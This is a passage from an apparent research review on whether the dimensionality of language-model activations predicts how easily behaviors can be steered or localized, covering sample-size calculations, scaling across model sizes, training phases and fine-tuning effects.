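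Concepts that seem simple can be hard to steer. In the responses, surface properties such as writing in capital letters or using emojis were the hardest. Steering succeeded in 7% to 15% of attempts on these concepts, depending on the model and method, compared with 13% to 27% for personas, topics and other broad qualities. Robertson and colleagues also found that very specific concepts tended to have higher granularity and to be harder to steer than abstract ones.

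### The missing test for localization

All these studies test whether geometry predicts steering success, but premise 4 also covers localization. No published study appears to correlate the participation ratio or intrinsic dimension with localization success across many behaviors. Elimadi's circuit-size test compared models on only one behavior, so it can't show whether such a correlation exists.

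Such a test would need more behaviors than most interpretability studies include. The number *n* needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = 3 + (2.80 / atanh(*r*))²

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, converts a correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3). The constant 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation.

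| True correlation | Independent behaviors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 20 |

A study of 20 behaviors has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.59 or stronger. It would miss a true correlation of 0.4, close to those that Robertson and colleagues found for granularity, more than half the time.

Measurement error raises the number of behaviors needed. Circuit size varies between searches, and dimensionality varies with the choice of inputs. If repeated measurements of each had a correlation of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.4 between the two would appear as about 0.28, and detecting it would take 98 behaviors instead of 47. Two closely related behaviors, such as refusing requests about weapons and about drugs, would add less information than two unrelated ones.

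The researcher would also have to choose the layer and the measure in advance. With 20 behaviors and no real relationship, the strongest of 30 independent correlations would typically be about 0.5, positive or negative. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so testing 30 layers would inflate the result less, but could still produce a convincing correlation by chance.

Much of the data needed to test steering already exists. The 150 concepts that Fan and colleagues used would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.23, and a researcher could compute the participation ratio from the same examples that produced the steering vectors. The comparison should include alignment, because a dimensionality measure is only worth computing if it predicts something that alignment doesn't. Testing localization would take far more work, because it would require several circuit searches for each of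 at least 47 behaviors.

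## How dimensionality changes with model size and training

An auditor who calibrates a forecast on a small model may want to use it on a larger one, or on the same model after more training. This works only if a given dimensionality means the same thing in both models. Most of the evidence concerns premise 1, because it shows what makes a count of directions rise or fall. Work on circuits in larger models is also relevant to premise 3.

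### Linear and intrinsic dimension in models of different sizes

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of dimension in seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated sentences from a 17-word template with 12 word categories, such as jobs, colors and animals, each containing 50 words. To make the text less varied, they tied neighboring positions so that choosing one word also fixed the next. This reduced the independent choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3.

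Their TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens regardless of model width. Linear dimension, which they measured as the number of principal directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, grew in proportion to width. Both results also held for ordinary text.

The proportional growth depends partly on the 99% threshold. Suppose the variance along the *i*-th principal direction is proportional to 1/*i*, and the layer's width grows from 512 to 4,096.

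| Measure | Width 512 | Width 4,096 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for 99% of the variance | 480 | 3,750 | 7.8× |
| Effective rank | 117 | 431 | 3.7× |
| Participation ratio | 28 | 48 | 1.7× |
| Stable rank | 6.8 | 8.9 | 1.3× |

The threshold count grows almost as fast as the width, while the participation ratio less than doubles. The result still shows that the spectrum has a long tail in models of every size. If the variance along the *i*th direction were proportional to 1/*i*², capturing 99% of the total variance would take only 54 directions at a width of 512 and 60 at a width of 4,096.

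Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio but chose not to interpret it, because it was lower than the TwoNN estimate for some text. Hadfield's example shows that this can happen without any error. Here, a set of directions equal in number to the participation ratio accounted for only 60% to 80% of the variance.

Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear dimension. Linear dimension also rose with the text's compressed file size, a rough measure of how varied the wording is. The rank correlation was 0.86 or more in seven of nine models (the Pythia models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). Intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation with compressed file size. An auditor who measures complexity by linear dimension may therefore rank a behavior as complex only because its prompts use more varied wording.

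*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) found similarly stable intrinsic dimensions in a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The table gives the highest estimate at any layer after the initial embeddings. The second estimator, by Levina and Bickel, uses more neighbors than TwoNN.

| Model | Width | TwoNN | Levina–Bickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
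| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Within each family, intrinsic dimension rises only slightly while the width at least doubles. The TwoNN estimate increases by 2% to 7% and the other estimate by 10% to 17%. The largest model has only about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, although the abstract describes the range as two orders of magnitude.

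The sample size may also make the models look more alike than they are. Mabrok used about 1,800 activations per layer, and nearest-neighbor estimates become lower bounds when there are too few points for the dimension. A larger sample could raise the estimates more for larger models than for smaller ones.

Effective rank can also grow much more slowly than width. *When Less is More* (2026) studied models that condense a passage into a series of memory vectors. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, the width grew fivefold, from 1,024 to 5,120, but the effective rank of these vectors rose only from 857 to 1,169. The number of vectors in the sample limits the effective rank, so a small sample could explain some of this slow growth.

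### More pathways without more dimensions

Even if dimensionality stays the same, a behavior's mechanism can involve more components in a larger model. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) looked for circuits in models that grade text, for example by rating the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. To test the circuits' reliability, they randomly split each task's prompts in half, ranked the connections separately on each half, and measured the overlap between the two top-100 lists. Overlap is the number of connections on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

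| Model | Grammar | Logical inference | Sentence similarity | Response quality | Review ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 35% | 65% | 77% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34% | 31% | 59% | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 75% | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 68% | 74% | 43% | 78% |

In the larger Gemma model, the results from the two halves of the data overlap less for inference and similarity. The attention heads and MLP layers identified from each half are still mostly the same, with a component overlap of 66.5% for similarity. Feldhus and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the larger model can pass a judgment through several equivalent pathways, and different ones rank highest in each half of the data.

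The evidence for this interpretation is weak. The overlap did not clearly fall on the other three tasks in Gemma, and in Qwen it fell clearly on one task and rose clearly on another. If a search picks 100 connections at random from a pool of *P* equally important ones, the expected overlap is about 50 / (*P* − 50). An overlap of 65% would then imply a pool of about 127 connections, and 31% a pool of about 211. But the overlap would also fall if the larger model had no extra pathways and its scores were noisier. A better test would be to delete the pathways found on one half of the data and check whether those found on the other half still work.

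They also found that the rating task and a yes-or-no version of it share fewer components in the larger models: 10 in Qwen2.5-7B but 2 in Qwen2.5-14B, and 7 in Gemma-3-12B but 3 in Gemma-3-27B. This could mean that the mechanism shrinks with model size, but it doesn't have to. The shared components come from connections that rank highly in both versions, so if rankings vary more in a larger model, fewer connections will appear on both lists, even if the mechanism is just as large.

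Redundancy can increase without changing the intrinsic dimension, because any number of components can write to the same direction. Suppose one attention head writes a rating *s* along a direction in a small model, and four heads each write *s*/4 along the same direction in a larger model. The dimensionality is 1 in both, but removing one head eliminates the signal in the small model and weakens it by only a quarter in the larger one. If the extra heads were backups that take over when another head is removed, removing one might have no effect.

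Feldhus and colleagues found something close to this combination. Their circuits included many connections, but steering along a single direction at one attention head in Gemma-3-12B moved a similarity rating smoothly from 3 to 4. Steering along one direction also worked in the larger models.

Extra components can raise the linear dimension while the intrinsic dimension stays the same. If four heads write *s*, *s*², *s*³ and *s*⁴ along four perpendicular directions, the activations span four dimensions but form a single curve. This could help explain why Lee and colleagues found that only the linear dimension grows with width, though they did not test the idea.

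For premise 3, redundancy would mean that a behavior could have the same dimensionality in a small model and a large one but a much larger mechanism in the large one. A forecast calibrated on the small model would then overestimate how easily the behavior can be localized in the large model.

### Three phases of pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank and the power-law exponent α through this stage in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they computed both measures from the final-layer activations at the last token of each of 15,000 sequences of web text.

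The models' prediction error fell steadily, but their effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

| Phase | Effective rank | Exponent α | Change in abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | Rises | Output is repetitive and ignores the context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Falls | Predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression | Falls | Rises | Answers to factual questions improve sharply |

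The warmup phase occurs while the learning rate, the size of the training steps, increases from near zero. Li and colleagues call the other two phases "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". They saw the same sequence at intermediate layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

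A Pythia model's predictions were compared with those of a simple lookup method to measure how closely the model follows phrase statistics. The method finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token from the tokens that followed that run. About 89% of these runs were five tokens or shorter. The rank correlation between the model's probabilities and the lookup method's peaked late in the expansion phase, then leveled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during compression, while accuracy on the science questions in SciQ rose during both phases.

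Two checkpoints can therefore have the same effective rank but very different abilities, if one comes from the expansion phase and the other from the compression phase. A fall in effective rank is also ambiguous, because it accompanies repetitive output in the warmup phase and better answers in the compression phase.

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a simplified model with linear features. The model first separates common tokens, then expands its representation to predict them more confidently. It learns rare tokens later and, because it has fewer dimensions than tokens, places much of the new information along directions that are already strong, which lowers the effective rank. This compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for every token. The same mechanism may cause compression in language models, but real transformers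 have many layers and nonlinear features. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

Other studies have found similar phases. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) used a different measure of dimension on 96 documents and found that the dimension in Pythia-1.4B fell sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found expansion followed by compression in separately trained models, though the timing and size of the changes differed between layers. A model trained first on formal logical derivations ended with a much lower effective rank than one trained only on ordinary language, so the amount of compression also depends on the training data.

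Model size may also affect the compression phase. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measured how much information a representation retains about the input and the output, instead of measuring directions. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the output, then discarded information about the input until they were close to the theoretical optimum. A 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but did not come close to optimal compression. An auditor who compares a small and a large model may therefore be comparing different stages of this process, even if both have finished training.

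In Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000 of training and then changed differently from layer to layer. Scores on tests of language and reasoning began to rise at about the same step. Before this point, more varied word choices gave a higher intrinsic dimension in both coherent and shuffled text. Afterwards, this effect remained for coherent text but nearly vanished for shuffled text. Lee and colleagues suggest that intrinsic dimension had come to reflect meaning more than surface variety.

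### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers train a model further after pretraining so that it follows instructions and gives better answers. Li and colleagues followed the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Tülu-3.1, through three such stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning**, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, raised the effective rank.
- **Direct preference optimization**, in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raised it further.
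- **Reinforcement learning on checkable answers**, such as solutions to math problems, lowered it.

They suggest that preference tuning expands the representation because its objective resembles contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of good and bad examples apart. As dimensionality fell during reinforcement learning, the model's solutions became less varied. On a set of competition math problems, the model did better after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256.

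Both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 1%. With 16 attempts at each, it solves 35% of the problems on average, and with 256 attempts, 96%. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 50% but lowers the second to zero, the average is 50% with either number of attempts. The model now solves the first problem more reliably but can no longer solve the second, which it used to solve occasionally.

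A lower effective rank after reinforcement learning may mean that the model uses fewer kinds of solution, but those that remain may not be easier to trace. The evidence for opposite effects comes from only one model and one sequence of training stages. Still, an auditor should recompute a dimensionality measure after each stage instead of relying on values from the base model.

Li and colleagues also suggest that expansion can make a fine-tuned model more sensitive to its training data. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints on one set of conversations and compared them with copies fine-tuned on a set closer to the test. With longer pretraining, the checkpoints' effective rank rose and their win rate against those copies fell from 14% to 9%. But longer pretraining changes much else about a model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

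### Effective rank, spread and performance

If effective rank reliably tracked performance, it could at least help an auditor recognize poorly trained models. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested whether it does by training 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the amount of data and the training settings, such as batch size (the number of examples per training step). They measured the effective rank of each model's output matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token.

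The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Among 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same prediction error, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank without reliably improving performance. Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the effective rank but had inconsistent effects on performance.

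Low rank alone is not enough to make small models get worse near the end of pretraining, though earlier work had blamed it for this decline in small Pythia models. Kulkarni and colleagues saw the effective rank of Pythia-14M drop sharply as its error rose. But when they trained an OLMo-style model of the same size on less data with smaller batches, its effective rank fell very low without any increase in error. However, storing the weights at lower precision did the most damage to the models with the lowest ranks.

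The output matrix consists of weights, so its rank can differ from the rank of the activations. Kulkarni and colleagues found little correlation between the two. They also found that the effective rank of the final activations hardly changed with the training settings and did not explain differences in performance. They recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training settings.

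Dispersion, another measure of geometry, is more closely linked to performance. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define it in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (ICLR 2026) as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between pairs of activations. They grouped 100,000 text segments by how well a model predicted them and found that final-layer activations were more spread out for groups the model predicted better. This pattern appeared in several model families and kinds of text, and was stronger in later layers.

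The dispersion of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's activations also grew during training, even among contexts that shared the same ten-token continuation. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text increased it further. Prediction improved when Li and colleagues added a term that pushes activations apart to the training objective, so the link between dispersion and prediction is probably at least partly causal.

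However, dispersion depends only on the average cosine, as alignment does, so it does not measure the number of dimensions. Activations split evenly between two opposite directions have a dispersion of about 1, even though they lie on a single line. If activations vary equally along 1,000 directions around a shared offset that supplies 90% of their squared length, their dispersion is only about 0.1, although their centered participation ratio is 1,000. Dispersion can therefore grow during training while effective rank falls.

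A more targeted version of the measure uses only the output matrix's vectors for relevant tokens. Li and colleagues added the average distance among the vectors for digits to the average distance between those vectors and the vectors for ordinary words. The sum ranked nine Qwen models in the same order as their accuracy on math problems. The sum covers only tokens related to the task, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the output matrix's effective rank is unreliable. The nine models also differ in size and in how much math training they received, so the distances may just reflect that training. An auditor can't use either measure to identify which behaviors within a model are easy to localize.

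### Following individual concepts through training

Nearly all of these measurements describe whole layers, which mix many concepts. A layer's dimensionality could rise because the model learns more concepts, even if each one occupies fewer directions. For example, if a layer went from 10 independent concepts with three equally used directions each to 40 with one direction each, its participation ratio would rise from 30 to 40.

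Wang, Mallinar and colleagues do follow individual concepts in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (November 2026). They tracked 12 concepts, including parts of speech, types of named entity and word frequency, across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At every layer and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe for each concept, recorded the directions it uses, and measured how strongly the model's prediction error responds to small changes along those directions.

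Their measure, Concept Energy, starts with the share of the error's squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions. They divide this by the share expected for the same number of random directions, take the base-2 logarithm, and subtract the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels. For example, activations in Pythia-1B have 2,048 dimensions and the part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions, so 15 random directions would receive about 0.73% of the squared gradient. If the real probe's directions received eight times that share and the control probe's directions received twice that share, Concept Energy would be 3 − 1 = 2.

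The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. But when Wang and colleagues instead used the step at which a concept had accumulated half of its total energy, that step came before the steepest rise for only 4 concepts in each model. They warn that high energy doesn't prove that the model uses a concept.

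The study can't show whether a concept spreads over more or fewer directions during training, because the labels fix the number of directions in advance. A probe with *k* classes uses *k* − 1 directions at every checkpoint, and a probe for a numerical quantity uses one. Wang and colleagues tried fewer directions for parts of speech. The energy curve had nearly the same shape with four or more directions as with all 15, but this doesn't mean that four directions contain the concept.

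The evidence doesn't establish that concepts become easier or harder to localize as models grow or train for longer. Results for individual concepts are mixed. Sparse probes needed fewer neurons per feature on average in larger models, while steering effects in Billa's experiments did not grow steadily with size. Sarkar and Deka's claim that causal dimensionality stays constant depends largely on how they set their threshold. For training time, Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that found stable circuits for linguistic tasks, even though whole-layer dimensionality changes a great deal.

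A direct test would measure each concept's control count and circuit size at every checkpoint and model size, taking the same precautions as a test of premise 3 within one model. Pythia's public checkpoints provide the models for this.
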